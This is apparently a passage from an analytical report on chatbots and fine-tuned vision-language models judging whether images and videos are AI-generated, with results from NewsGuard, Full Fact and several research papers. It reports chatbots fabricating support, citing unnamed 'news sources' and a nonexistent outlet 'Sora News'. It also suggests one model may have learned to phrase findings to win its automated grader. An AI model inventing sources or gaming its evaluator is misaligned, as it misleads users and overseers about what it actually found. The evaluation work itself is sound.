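Grok's stated case against the café video relied on text, namely the caption and the lack of any news reports that it could find. A chatbot can also judge the pixels or check for a provenance signal, which is a watermark or signed record attached to a file that shows how the file was made. Only an answer based on the pixels tests the chatbot's visual judgement. A chatbot that finds a fact check on the web can be right about a clip it could not have judged by looking, and might have been wrong about the same clip before the fact check appeared.

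The text posted with a video can also mislead a chatbot. Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026) describes a genuine video of a burning building in Glasgow that someone had posted with a caption placing it in Tel Aviv. Grok repeated the false location, answering that the video showed firefighters in Tel Aviv. It also labelled a real photograph of the fire as AI-made.

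### NewsGuard's test

*AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) describes how NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, tested whether three chatbots recognise generated video. Analysts made 20 clips with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, each illustrating a false claim that had already spread online. They uploaded each clip with Sora's moving logo and again after removing the logo with a free tool. Each time they asked "is this real" and "is this AI-generated", so each chatbot gave 40 answers about clips with the logo and 40 about clips without it.

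| | Recognised as AI-generated, logo removed | Failure rate, logo removed (%) | Failure rate, logo left in (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 2 of 40 | 95 | 30 |
| ChatGPT | 3 of 40 | 92.5 | 7.5 |
| Gemini | 9 of 40 | 78 | 0 |

Gemini did best, but it still failed 78% of tests. Refusals to answer also counted as failures because they did not tell the user that the video was AI-generated. For a newsroom, "I can't tell" is a much safer answer than "this is real", so it would help to know how many of the failures were refusals. Probably few were, since ChatGPT disclosed in only 2.5% of tests that it could not detect AI-generated content, compared with 10% for Gemini and 13% for Grok.

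Some of the wrong answers included invented support. One clip showed a US immigration agent arresting a six-year-old. ChatGPT and Gemini both placed the arrest at the US–Mexico border and described it as consistent with or confirmed by "news sources". Another clip, with its Sora logo still visible, illustrated a false claim that Pakistan had sent Chinese-made fighter jets to Iran. Grok read the logo correctly but attributed the clip to "Sora News", an outlet that does not exist.

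OpenAI's spokesman acknowledged that ChatGPT cannot tell whether AI made a piece of content, but did not explain why it seldom tells users this. Google's spokesman pointed to SynthID, the company's invisible watermark, and said Google had announced verification only for content made with its own AI. xAI did not reply.

In a small extra test, NewsGuard made five images with Google's own generator, Nano Banana Pro, and removed their visible marks. Gemini recognised all five, probably because the invisible watermark survived and not because Gemini is good at judging images. Google had added a check for this watermark to the Gemini app two months earlier (Kohli and Richardson, 2025, *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*).

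The sample is small, and its 40 answers are not independent because they come from 20 clips, each used twice. Gemini's lead over ChatGPT is only six answers and could be luck, but failure rates of 78% and above are too high to be luck.

A more serious limit is that NewsGuard included no real clips, so its results can't be used to estimate how often these chatbots would reject genuine footage, as Grok did with the café video. The failures are consistent with the benchmarks, in which many models also accept most fakes.

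The test does not isolate visual judgement either. Every clip illustrated a claim already known to be false, so a web search could have led to the right answer. Chomnalez and Marchl noticed that a visible logo seemed to prompt more thorough searches for fact checks, so some of the improvement with the logo may have come from those searches.

NewsGuard does not name the model versions. The Decoder presumes they were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models.

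### Full Fact's analysis

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, published a broader analysis in August 2026. Since February, its reporters had been writing a neutral question about each claim they were checking and putting it to chatbots just before publishing their article, then again afterwards to see whether the article had changed the answer. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4 through an API, which lets software send questions to a model directly.

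In the first five months, Full Fact recorded 39 major errors, 33 of them before publication and six after. It counts by claim, so one error can involve several models. Sorted by kind, the 33 earlier ones are:

| Error | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a generated or altered picture or clip as real | 14 | An AI-generated video of a small boat crossing the English Channel |
| Giving a genuine picture or clip the wrong place, date or event | 10 | Spanish football fans described as a protest in Albania |
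| Taking a video game or television drama for real events | 2 | A fighter jet shot down in a game |
| Calling genuine footage AI-generated | 1 | A market fire in the United Arab Emirates in 2020 |
| Getting a claim wrong that did not depend on a picture or clip | 6 | A false report about King Charles |

Nearly a third of the errors were thus about where, when or in what circumstances genuine material was filmed. Better intuitive physics would not have prevented them, because the same physical laws apply whether a crowd of football fans, for example, is in Spain or Albania.

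Grok was involved in 23 of the 33 errors and ChatGPT in nine. Full Fact does not give the total number of questions, so nobody can work out an error rate for either. Five months of daily fact-checking could have produced many correct answers that the list leaves out.

The second round of questions shows how much the answers depend on the web. All the models that had judged a fake picture of a broken aeroplane window to be real gave correct answers once Full Fact's article was online. Chatbots sometimes answer the same question differently by chance, but several of the corrected answers cited Full Fact's articles. Two Gemini models still judged an AI-generated image of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission to be real.

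OpenAI objected that testing through an API does not reproduce the usual experience of ChatGPT. It also said that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files, and that this matters for interpreting the results. The second point is important here. A model that gets only a link may never receive the picture, in which case its answer says nothing about its visual judgement. (For Grok, a question about a post is close to normal use.)

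Google replied that the Gemini models were out of date and that Full Fact had used a developer channel most people never see. It said that when it put the same claims to the Gemini website, "they were consistently debunked". The complaint about age is fair for the two 2.5 models but less so for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is newer. Google ran its retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when the fact checks were already online, so the retest is comparable with Full Fact's second round and does not show how Gemini would have answered before anyone had checked the claims. X did not respond.

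### Other tests in 2026

The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026) describes a test in which its journalists ran more than 1,000 scans of real and fake material with over a dozen detectors and chatbots. The tools were better at recognising real images than fake ones, and did well on real videos, including iPhone recordings and news clips. Most missed AI alterations to real photographs. ChatGPT failed to recognise an image it had created moments before. The article mostly groups chatbots with specialised detectors, so the results do not give a false-alarm rate for any one chatbot.

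There is little later evidence on pictures. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026) describes an altered photograph from a White House dinner in September. Grok repeatedly called it authentic, ChatGPT and Gemini rejected it, and Microsoft's Copilot said there was not enough evidence. This suggests that the products differ, but the comparison covers only one photograph.

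Chatbots seem to do better with written claims. In a test by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, popular chatbots mostly debunked false narratives from China, Iran and Russia (Huo, 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*). Chatbots can answer such questions by searching for reliable reports, so this was not a retest of how well they judge footage.

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of NewsGuard's video test with newer models. Any new clips for a repeat would have to come from a different generator, because OpenAI has discontinued Sora.

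### Watermarks and signed records

Checking for a provenance signal is a separate task from judging a picture, even when a chatbot does both in the same chat. Two kinds of signal are widely used. Google DeepMind's SynthID is an invisible watermark in the picture or sound itself. Content Credentials are a signed record of a file's origin and editing history, stored with the file in a format that many companies share. The record can hold more detail than a watermark, but a screenshot or file conversion can remove it.

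The table combines the providers' own pages, Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* and a help page from OpenAI, with an overview of the newer tools by the European Broadcasting Union, EBU (2026):

| Checker | Looks for | Accepts video? | Whose AI content it recognises by watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini app | SynthID, Content Credentials | Yes, under 90 seconds and up to 100 MB | Google's |
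| OpenAI's verification page | SynthID, Content Credentials | No | OpenAI's |
| Meta's checker | Meta's own watermark, Content Seal | Yes, up to 50 MB | Meta's |
| TikTok's checker | Invisible watermarks, Content Credentials | Yes, up to 100 MB | That of TikTok's owner, ByteDance |

OpenAI now uses SynthID too, but Gemini's check still recognises only the watermarks of Google's own tools. Someone with a suspicious clip therefore has to try each company's checker, and none of them will detect a clip from a generator that adds no watermark.

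A missing signal does not show that footage is real. OpenAI says its tool may find nothing in a file that OpenAI's software made if the file predates the watermarks, if an unsupported product made it, or if compression or cropping damaged the signal. Google tells users that if Gemini finds no SynthID watermark, Google AI did not create or edit the file, but further down the same page it says the watermark may become undetectable after many alterations. According to the EBU, Reuters found in July 2026 that Meta's checker missed some of Meta's own AI images after they were cropped.

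A detected signal is far more informative than a missing one. In October 2026, Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Officer Helping Mother Bear Free Her Stuck Cub* (2026) used OpenAI's tool to find a SynthID watermark in a viral clip. The tool does not accept video, so Lead Stories presumably gave it a still, a workaround that the EBU says journalists have tried. The watermark shows only that an OpenAI tool probably processed the picture, not how much the tool changed, so a genuine photograph retouched with AI could carry the same mark.

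Signed records can also support the claim that footage is real, which a check for AI watermarks cannot do. In May 2026, Google announced in *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited* that its Pixel 8, 9 and 10 phones would sign videos as they record them, as the Pixel 10 already did with photographs. An intact record is good evidence that a camera made the file, though the camera may have been pointing at a screen. Most footage that strangers send to a newsroom will have no such record, because the phone never made one or an app removed it on the way.

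## Training methods that improve judgement

If a clip has no watermark or signed record, a model has to judge it by what it shows, and most models do that badly. Fine-tuning open models on labelled clips can help. The trained models usually flag many more faults than before, but some also reject many more genuine clips.

### TRAVL

A model that encodes each frame separately has no direct information about which patch in one frame shows the same thing as a patch in the next. Motamed and colleagues designed TRAVL to supply it. In LLaVA-NeXT it works like this:

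1. The vision encoder divides each of 64 frames into 729 patches, which makes 46,656 in all.
2. A tracking program, CoTracker, follows the centre of each patch from frame to frame. It starts new tracks at regular intervals to pick up objects that have just appeared.
3. Software turns the tracks into a mask *M*, a table of ones and zeros with a row and a column for every patch. The entry Mᵢⱼ is 1 if the same track passes through patches *i* and *j*, and 0 if not.
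4. An attention layer, in which each patch draws information from others, compares all the patches within each frame. This captures structure and can help reveal a duplicated or deformed object.
5. A second attention layer compares patches in different frames, but only where the mask is 1.
6. The connector converts the result for the language model.

For each patch, the second attention layer computes a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*, which are lists of *d* numbers. The new features of patch *i* are

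yᵢ = sum of aᵢⱼ vⱼ over every *j* with Mᵢⱼ = 1,

where the weights are

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) ÷ (sum of exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d) over every *m* with Mᵢₘ = 1).

Each patch gets a weighted average of the values on its own path, with more weight on patches whose keys match its query. Patches off the path get zero weight, however similar they look. If the path contains only two patches, with scores of 2 and 0 before the exponential, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12.

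Suppose a falling ball appears in patch 300 of one frame. The grid has 27 patches per row, so the ball might appear in patch 327 of the next frame and patch 354 of the one after. The mask links these three patches and leaves out the table beside them. If the ball vanishes, its track has no visible point in later frames, so the links stop.

The second layer works on overlapping windows of 4 to 16 frames to save memory. Motamed and colleagues consider 16 frames enough for sudden faults, such as an object vanishing, but acknowledge that short windows limit reasoning over longer stretches of video.

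The vision encoder and the language model stay frozen, so training changes only the new attention layers and the connector. The training set has 19,708 question-answer pairs about 3,482 videos, of which 1,961 are real and 1,521 are implausible generated clips. Both groups get the same kinds of question, so the model can't infer the answer from the form of the question. People described what went wrong in most of the generated clips, and GPT-4o turned the descriptions into questions and answers.

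The table shows the results on ImplausiBench as percentages. The last column gives the share of implausible clips for which human graders accepted the model's explanation.

| LLaVA-NeXT | Implausible clips flagged | Real clips accepted | Balanced accuracy | Implausible clips correctly explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.0 | 98.7 | 54.4 | 3.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.3 | 45.3 | 64.3 | 34.0 |
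| Attention between frames only | 82.7 | 52.0 | 67.4 | 46.0 |
| Attention within frames only | 84.7 | 53.3 | 69.0 | 42.7 |
| TRAVL | 84.0 | 57.3 | 70.7 | 52.7 |

Most of the improvement in balanced accuracy came from the data. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of data raised it by 10 points, and TRAVL's attention layers added another 6. The layers cut false alarms from 82 to 64 of the 150 real clips, but did not help the model catch noticeably more violations. They also improved its explanations. Of the implausible clips it flagged, the model correctly explained about 41% after ordinary fine-tuning and 63% with TRAVL.

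The benefit of following objects between frames is less clear. Balanced accuracy differed by only 1.7 points between the full method and attention within frames, which uses no tracks, and with so few clips that gap could easily be due to chance. Motamed and colleagues report no control in which the mask follows random paths, so some of the benefit may come from having more layers to train.

After TRAVL training, the model rejects 43% of real clips, up from about 1%. Human graders, who also required a correct account of the real clips, accepted 47.3% of its answers about them. Averaged with its 52.7% on implausible clips, this gives a score of 50%, slightly below the untrained model's 51% and far below Gemini 2.5 Pro's 71%. The older model Video-ChatGPT gained even less from TRAVL. Its human-graded score rose from 0 to 12.0% on implausible clips but fell from 72.0% to 42.7% on real ones.

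In use, the tracker also has to run on every clip, and blur or objects passing in front of each other can cause tracking errors.

### PhyDetEx

PhyDetEx, by Wang and colleagues, leaves the model's design alone and concentrates on the training examples. The researchers built these in four steps:

1. They chose real videos that show a clear physical interaction and have a written caption.
2. A language model rewrote each caption so that the event became impossible, and kept the rest of the scene.
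3. The generator HunyuanVideo made a clip from the new caption.
4. Qwen2.5-VL 72B, which they told that the clips were generated, checked whether the impossible event was visible. They discarded the pairs that failed.

This left 2,588 paired videos. The two videos in a pair have similar content, so a model can't separate them by learning, for example, that surfing is plausible and cooking is not.

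Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, a correction of rank 8, the size used here, is the product of a 1,000-by-8 table and an 8-by-1,000 table. That means training 16,000 numbers instead of a million. The model learns to write "yes" or "no" and then an explanation. The quantity that training reduces is

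loss = −(sum of log *p* over the words of the target answer),

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to each word after seeing the video, the question and the earlier words. A right word with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11.

| | Implausible clips flagged (%) | Plausible clips accepted (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) | Explanation score (0–5) |
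|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Wang and colleagues' own test* | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.2 | 86.4 | 71.8 | 1.66 |
| PhyDetEx | 75.6 | 89.2 | 82.4 | 4.24 |
| *Impossible Videos, physics clips* | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64.9 | 69.8 | 67.4 | 1.73 |
| PhyDetEx | 86.4 | 87.1 | 86.8 | 4.20 |

Unlike TRAVL, PhyDetEx caught more violations without raising more false alarms. Its explanations also improved, although a small language model graded them by comparing them with people's notes. In one clip, a boat stays still in a strong current. PhyDetEx correctly called the clip implausible, but wrongly explained that the boat was moving upstream.

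In the training pairs, every implausible clip is generated and every plausible one is real, so PhyDetEx could have learned to recognise generated footage instead of bad physics. The test results show that it did not rely on this alone. The researchers' own test includes 250 plausible clips, of which 148 are real and 102 are generated. A model that rejected everything generated would accept at most the 148 real clips, or 59%. PhyDetEx accepted 223, including at least 75 of the generated ones.

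Wang and colleagues argue that models have enough capacity for this task but fail because their original training contained too few implausible examples. Two results support this explanation. A small correction to a 7-billion-parameter model produced a large gain, and Qwen3-VL 8B, without further training, matched the much larger Qwen2.5-VL 72B on their test, where both had a balanced accuracy of 72.6%.

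The argument is plausible for conspicuous violations. But the filter in step 4 kept only the violations that an existing model could detect when told the clip was generated. The results are therefore weak evidence about subtle violations, since detecting those might require better perception as well as more examples. PhyDetEx still missed about a quarter of the implausible clips in its own test.

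Better physical judgement does not make PhyDetEx a good judge of authenticity. In a test on 50 clips from each of several generators, it rated 52% of CogVideoX1.5's clips as plausible, 72% of Veo 3.1's and 86% of Sora 2's. It therefore flagged 14% of the Sora 2 clips as implausible, close to the 13% of real clips it flagged on Impossible Videos. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different clips, but a flag from PhyDetEx would hardly help to tell a Sora 2 clip from a real one.

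### VideoVeritas

In *VIDEOVERITAS*, Tan, Lan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge directly whether footage is real. They started from Qwen3-VL-8B, which misses most generated clips, and suspected that its perception of fine detail was too weak.

The first stage uses about 4,000 clips and direct preference optimisation, a method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. For faults that require a close look, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the better answers with the help of a list of observations about the clip. To get worse ones, the researchers gave Qwen the wrong label and let it invent a justification. Training lowers

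loss = −log σ(β [log(p_better / p′_better) − log(p_worse / p′_worse)]),

where *p* is the probability that the model now gives to an answer, *p*′ is the probability it gave before this training, β is a constant and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one. Some clips, such as parodies, are easier to recognise from general knowledge than from small flaws. For these, Qwen's own answers counted as better, so that training would not destroy an ability it already had.

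The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and a program rewards the good ones. Before it practises on real and generated clips, the model does exercises in perception:

- It follows an object through a video, or finds when and where a described event happens. The reward is the overlap between its answer and the true place and time.
- It counts circles, squares and triangles that software has pasted into a video, some of them small and briefly visible. If there are four circles and it answers three, it is wrong by a quarter and gets a reward of 0.75 for that shape.

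The model writes four answers to each question. Each answer's score is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, the first two answers score +1 and become more likely, and the others score −1 and become less likely. Exercises made with pasted shapes need no human labels, so researchers can make as many as they like.

Tan and colleagues tested the result on nine generators that were absent from the training data. All figures are percentages:

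| | Qwen3-VL-8B | VideoVeritas | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Generated clips caught: general scenes* | | | |
| Wan 2.5 | 41.6 | 79.3 | 73.9 |
| Kling 2.5 Turbo | 19.2 | 78.6 | 73.9 |
| Hailuo 2.3 | 13.0 | 78.1 | 76.0 |
| Seedance 1.0 Pro | 20.7 | 75.7 | 81.2 |
| Jimeng 3.0 Pro | 12.5 | 68.4 | 71.8 |
| Sora 2 | 7.4 | 41.1 | 54.4 |
| *Generated clips caught: people and faces* | | | |
| FantasyTalking | 0.9 | 87.5 | 52.7 |
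| Phantom | 7.0 | 76.6 | 60.8 |
| OmniAvatar | 1.4 | 30.5 | 60.2 |
| *Real clips wrongly flagged* | | | |
| General scenes | 5–9 | 6–7 | 27–28 |
| People and faces | under 1 | 18–19 | 30 |

(The last two rows follow from the published accuracy and share of fakes caught, if a test has equal numbers of real and generated clips. The F1 scores fit this for all the generators except Seedance, which these two rows leave out.)

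On general scenes, VideoVeritas catches several times as many fakes as its base model, with about the same rate of false alarms. On faces, false alarms rise from almost none to nearly one in five. That would be a serious problem for a newsroom, because much of its footage shows someone talking to a camera. VideoVeritas also misses most clips from Sora 2 and OmniAvatar.

The perception exercises named in the paper's title accounted for a small part of the gain in accuracy. Across the nine generators and a small set of clips that contradict known facts, average accuracy was about 59% before training, 77.8% after training without the exercises and 80.9% with them. The exercises helped most with Sora 2, where the share of fakes caught rose from 31.3% to 41.1%. Leaving out the preference stage lowered accuracy more. A version trained only by reinforcement learning on a similar amount of data averaged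 69.1% on the nine generators, compared with 79.2% for the full method.

### Verus-Insight and the quality of explanations

Tan and colleagues also wanted the model to explain its verdicts better. They had Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 compare answers from two versions, one trained with the perception exercises and one without, on clips that both versions had judged correctly. The version trained with the exercises won 76.5% of the comparisons on how finely it broke a scene into parts. But the judges read only the text and were told not to assume anything about the video, so they could have preferred an explanation full of invented detail. When Zhang and colleagues compared VideoVeritas's explanations with human annotations, most of the faults it named did not match any in the annotations.

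Their own model, Verus-Insight, also starts from Qwen3-VL-8B and learns from such annotations, with a training set of 8,411 clips. For each marked fault, the researchers wrote a neutral question about what to inspect, such as whether a hand keeps its shape while it holds a cup, and paired it with the person's observation. They added questions with normal answers so that the model wouldn't learn to report a fault every time it asked a question. The finished set has 11,745 questions whose answers report a fault and 24,359 whose answers report nothing wrong.

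Training has three stages. The model first practises tracking objects and writing lists of questions. It then learns to produce the whole analysis, from a description of the clip through the questions and findings to the verdict. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards each analysis by the formula

r = C × (0.2 + 0.8 × Q).

*C* is 1 if the verdict is right and the answer has the required form, and 0 otherwise. For a generated clip, *Q* is the F1 score of the model's list of faults against the faults people marked. For a real clip, *Q* is 1 if the model lists no faults and 0 otherwise.

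If a model correctly judges a clip to be generated and its fault score is 0.5, the reward is therefore 0.6. If it identifies no correct fault, the reward is 0.2. A wrong verdict gets zero, however good the observations are. VideoVeritas's reward for judging clips, by contrast, depended only on the verdict and the format.

| | Verus-Bench, before | Verus-Bench, after | RewardData, before | RewardData, after |
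|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy of verdicts (%) | 66.7 | 89.1 | 48.8 | 94.8 |
| Named faults that match an annotation (%) | 5.2 | 17.1 | 1.9 | 33.7 |
| Annotated faults that the model names (%) | 14.0 | 15.0 | 18.1 | 37.4 |

On Verus-Bench, the explanations improved mainly because the model named fewer faults that the annotators had not marked. It found hardly any more of the faults they had marked. The gain on RewardData was larger, but it is weaker evidence of how the model would perform on new footage because RewardData overlaps with the training data.

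A further weakness of these scores is that Gemini 3.1 Pro checked whether named faults matched the annotations both during training and in the final test. Verus-Insight may therefore have learned to phrase its findings in a way that Gemini marks as matches. Zhang and colleagues note that automatic matching is no substitute for independent human checks. However, reinforcement learning accounted for only part of the difference. Without it, balanced accuracy on Verus-Bench was still 86.5%, and the fault score was 13.5% instead of 16.0%.

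One of the paper's failure cases shows how a correct verdict can still mislead a checker. In a generated farmyard clip, a plank lifts itself off the ground and turns upright. Verus-Insight correctly concluded that the clip was fake, but it inspected a chicken's anatomy and the shape of the barn and reported a fault other than the plank's movement.

Verdicts and explanations often improve together, but one can improve without the other. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, TRAVL improved explanations far more than verdicts. The written list of questions improved Verus-Insight's explanations but not its verdicts.

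### Catching violations and accepting real clips

When a trained model catches more violations, the cause may be only a shift in its response bias. An experiment by Wang and colleagues shows how easily training data can produce such a shift. They retrained their model on different selections of clips and tested it on Impossible Videos:

| Training data | Implausible clips flagged (%) | Real clips accepted (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) |
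|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,588 paired videos | 86.4 | 87.1 | 86.8 |
| A random 2,000 of them | 98.3 | 70.8 | 84.6 |
| Some pairs replaced by unrelated clips | 2.4 | 99.8 | 51.1 |
| Implausible clips only | 100.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 |

Training on 2,000 videos instead of 2,588 barely changed the balanced accuracy but raised the false alarm rate from 13% to 29%. Breaking up some of the pairs made the model accept nearly every video. A newsroom that fine-tuned its own checker could get either result from a seemingly minor change in the training data.

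The same effect may explain TRAVL's false alarms. Motamed and colleagues attribute them to training data that lean towards implausible examples and include too narrow a range of real scenes. Most of the clips are real, but most of the real ones are unrelated to the generated ones. The staged physics experiments that make up much of the set have 198 filmed clips and 894 implausible versions, so the model may have learned that such scenes are usually implausible. If so, adding more filmed clips of the same scenes would reduce the false alarms, and adding more generated ones could increase them.

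Developers sometimes deliberately train a model to lean towards reporting faults. *WorldPhy* (2026), a benchmark for generated robot videos, trains a judge that gives a reason and then a yes-or-no score for each of six physical aspects. The model tended to miss subtle violations, so training penalised mistakes on violations more heavily than mistakes on normal footage. This suits developers looking for faults in clips they know are generated, where a false alarm does little harm. It does much more harm when a newsroom wrongly calls a witness's video fake.

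A fair comparison would set every model to the same rate of false alarms and then ask how many fakes it catches. The papers on TRAVL and PhyDetEx report only one setting for each model, so TRAVL's 84% and PhyDetEx's 86% look alike even though their false alarms differ by a factor of three. (They also come from different tests.)

The same choice arises with specialised detectors. *MotionPhys* (2026), which judges clips by the paths their pixels follow, accepted 84.2% of the real videos in the benchmark GenBuster++ and caught 72.8% of the fakes. VideoVeritas's figures imply that it accepted about 88% of the real videos and caught about 95% of the fakes. However, VideoVeritas was trained on an earlier collection from the makers of GenBuster++, so the benchmark was not entirely new to it.

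### New generators and new kinds of violation

ImplausiBench does not test whether TRAVL works on new generators, because Pika, Runway and Kling supplied clips for both its training set and the benchmark. PhyDetEx was tested on new generators. All its generated training clips came from HunyuanVideo, while the implausible clips in its own test came from Wan 2.1 and CogVideoX. It detected three-quarters of them, so it learned more than the style of one generator. However, most of the implausible test clips came from a small, fairly weak model, and better generators make fewer visible mistakes.

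VideoVeritas was 93.1% accurate on clips similar to its training data and averaged 79.2% on clips from the nine new generators. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, VideoVeritas and Verus-Insight both did far better on RewardData, which had supplied training clips for both, than on Artifact-Bench and ViF-Bench, where they scored 58 to 67%. Those lower scores are a better indication of how well they would do on unfamiliar footage.

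Training may not prepare a model for new kinds of violation. In *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) tested the idea that models fail to learn general rules because they only watch. They used reinforcement learning to train models that could act in a simulated environment and see the results. The models got better at the task they practised, but the skill did not reliably carry over to related tasks, even when these looked similar and followed the same physical principles. Models trained without interaction had the same limitation.

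This is a reason to doubt that PhyDetEx's success shows that training gives models a general understanding of physics. Another is that Esfahani and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model's performance dropped sharply on familiar lighting faults when a different method had produced them. Training on PhyDetEx's varied clips may still generalize better than training on a single simulated task. Researchers could test this by leaving one kind of violation, such as hovering objects, out of the training set and checking whether the model still catches it.

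## Aids at the time of judging

People who use a commercial chatbot usually can't retrain it, but they can change its input and instructions. The easiest aid is to tell the model to reason before it answers.

### Reasoning step by step

Morita and colleagues tested this on shadows with 19 open models. In one instruction, they asked the models to reason step by step. In another, they also pointed out clues about the light, such as neighbouring shadows and the sky. The table gives average balanced accuracy in per cent. The last column shows results for a different aid, a shadow drawn by an image generator.

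| | Chance | Unaided | Step by step | Step by step, with clues named | With a drawn shadow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring the direction of a missing shadow | 33.3 | 35.6 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 58.9 |
| Judging a single picture | 50.0 | 50.6 | 48.4 | 50.5 | – |
| Choosing from a pair | 50.0 | 51.4 | 50.4 | 51.0 | 73.5 |

Reasoning made no useful difference. Some models' scores moved by several points, and one fell by 19, but the changes went in both directions.

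Reasoning does sometimes help with visual judgement. GPT-5.2 judged distances much better with reasoning when an object's height in the picture was misleading. The shadow experiment covers only open models. Reasoning also cannot make up for a clue that a model has missed.

### Borrowing a shadow

The drawn shadow comes from a procedure with three steps:

1. The vision-language model receives a picture of the object without its shadow. It writes an instruction asking an image editor to add one, but does not say which way the shadow should fall.
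2. The editor, FLUX.1-Kontext-dev, draws the shadow.
3. The same vision-language model reads the direction of the drawn shadow. In the paired test, it instead chooses which of the two pictures, the correct one or the mirrored one, matches the drawing.

All 19 models got better at inferring the direction. Gemma-4-31B rose from 42.0% to 79.7%, and from 50.3% to 89.6% on pairs, where people scored 90.9%. Two small Qwen models stayed at 50% on pairs. They also scored 50% when asked whether a visible shadow pointed left or right, so a drawing helped them little.

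Part of the gain on pairs may come from a clue other than the shadow. The drawing starts from the shadow-free picture, in which the object faces its original way, whereas the false picture mirrors both the object and its shadow. A model could therefore find the match by comparing only the objects. Using the shadow-free picture as the reference would show how much this matters, but Morita and colleagues report no such control. This problem does not affect the gain on inference.

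The paired test also gives no false-alarm rate, because every pair contains one false picture. On average, the aided models still chose the false picture 26.5% of the time. The inference results allow a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate for single photographs. If a checker rejected every photograph in which the drawn and real shadows pointed in different directions (left, right or towards the viewer), it would reject about a fifth of genuine photographs with Gemma-4-31B reading the drawings, and about two-fifths with an average model.

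In practice, someone checking a stranger's photograph has no copy without the shadow. Morita and colleagues came closer to this situation when they gave FLUX the mirrored pictures and told it to make the shadow fit the scene's lighting. People judged that FLUX moved the shadow to the correct one of the three directions in 83.2% of scenes. An editor that always moved the shadow, choosing at random between the other two directions, would be right 50% of the time. Morita and colleagues did not test how often FLUX would also move a shadow that was already right.

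Each edit takes 5 to 25 seconds, which is acceptable for one suspicious picture but slow for a day's uploads.

### Do generators hold the missing knowledge?

Morita and colleagues conclude that image generators hold the knowledge that vision-language models lack. To check that the gain came from the generator and not from the extra steps, they replaced its drawings with real shadows pasted in at chosen angles. Ten models then read the direction:

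| Shadow shown to the model | Agreement with the true direction (%) |
|---|---|
| Pasted in at a random angle | 30.7 |
| Pasted in at the true angle | 67.9 |
| Drawn by FLUX | 65.0 |

The procedure does not help when the shadow points at random, so the information about the light must come from FLUX. Three people who did not know the right answers found that FLUX had chosen the correct direction in 85.9% of scenes. Gemma-4-31B also scored well above chance with three other generators, from 61.0% to 79.0%.

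(FLUX is not quite as close to the truth as 65.0% against 67.9% suggests. Some weak readers did better with its drawings than with the true shadows, perhaps because it draws them more clearly. Gemma-4-31B scored 86.8% with the true shadows and 79.7% with FLUX's.)

This is good evidence that generators encode the direction of light in a usable form. The evidence that vision-language models lack this information is weaker, since it rests on their wrong answers and on the failure of step-by-step reasoning. The probes for colour and material showed that a model can encode a fact without using it, and nobody has probed vision-language models for the direction of light.

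The experiment does not show why the two kinds of model differ. Morita and colleagues suggest the reason is that a generator has to reproduce lighting during training, while a model trained to write text does not. But FLUX and the vision-language models also differ in their data and design. A fairer test would be to train the same vision-language model with and without an extra task of reconstructing pictures.

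Even what a generator has learned may be too coarse for forensic work, because choosing correctly among three directions would not reveal an error as small as the one in post C.

### Measuring instead of asking

A model's impression of a clip can also give way to a measurement. For Principia, the benchmark of paired objects, Thozhiyoor and colleagues use a program called SAM3 to follow both objects, starting from points that a person has marked. Other software finds the events that matter, such as the frame in which each block reaches the bottom of its slope. From these it computes two quantities, F₁ and F₂, that should be equal, and the score

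S = 1 − |F₁ − F₂| / (|F₁| + |F₂|).

For the two sliding blocks, F₁ and F₂ are simply the arrival times. If one block takes 1.00 seconds and the other 1.22, then

S = 1 − 0.22/2.22 ≈ 0.90.

Equal times would give 1. Playing the clip at half speed doubles both times, so S stays the same. For other phenomena, F₁ and F₂ are ratios. With two falling balls, for example, the ratio of the heights should equal the square of the ratio of the times.

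Thozhiyoor and colleagues used this method to score six video generators. Each generator received the first frame of a real experiment and a description of what should happen. Some of the results:

| | Falling balls | Sliding blocks | Blocks pushed by a ball | Mean of all eight phenomena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2-14B | 0.540 | 0.709 | 0.017 | 0.419 |
| Gemini Omni Flash | 0.295 | 0.852 | 0.054 | 0.409 |
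| Veo 3.1 | 0.524 | 0.387 | 0.000 | 0.379 |
| Wan2.2-5B | 0.220 | 0.307 | 0.067 | 0.205 |
| Cosmos-2.5-14B | 0.365 | 0.319 | 0.015 | 0.199 |
| Cosmos-2.5-2B | 0.378 | 0.078 | 0.074 | 0.148 |
| Real recordings | 0.934 | 0.963 | 1.000 | 0.949 |

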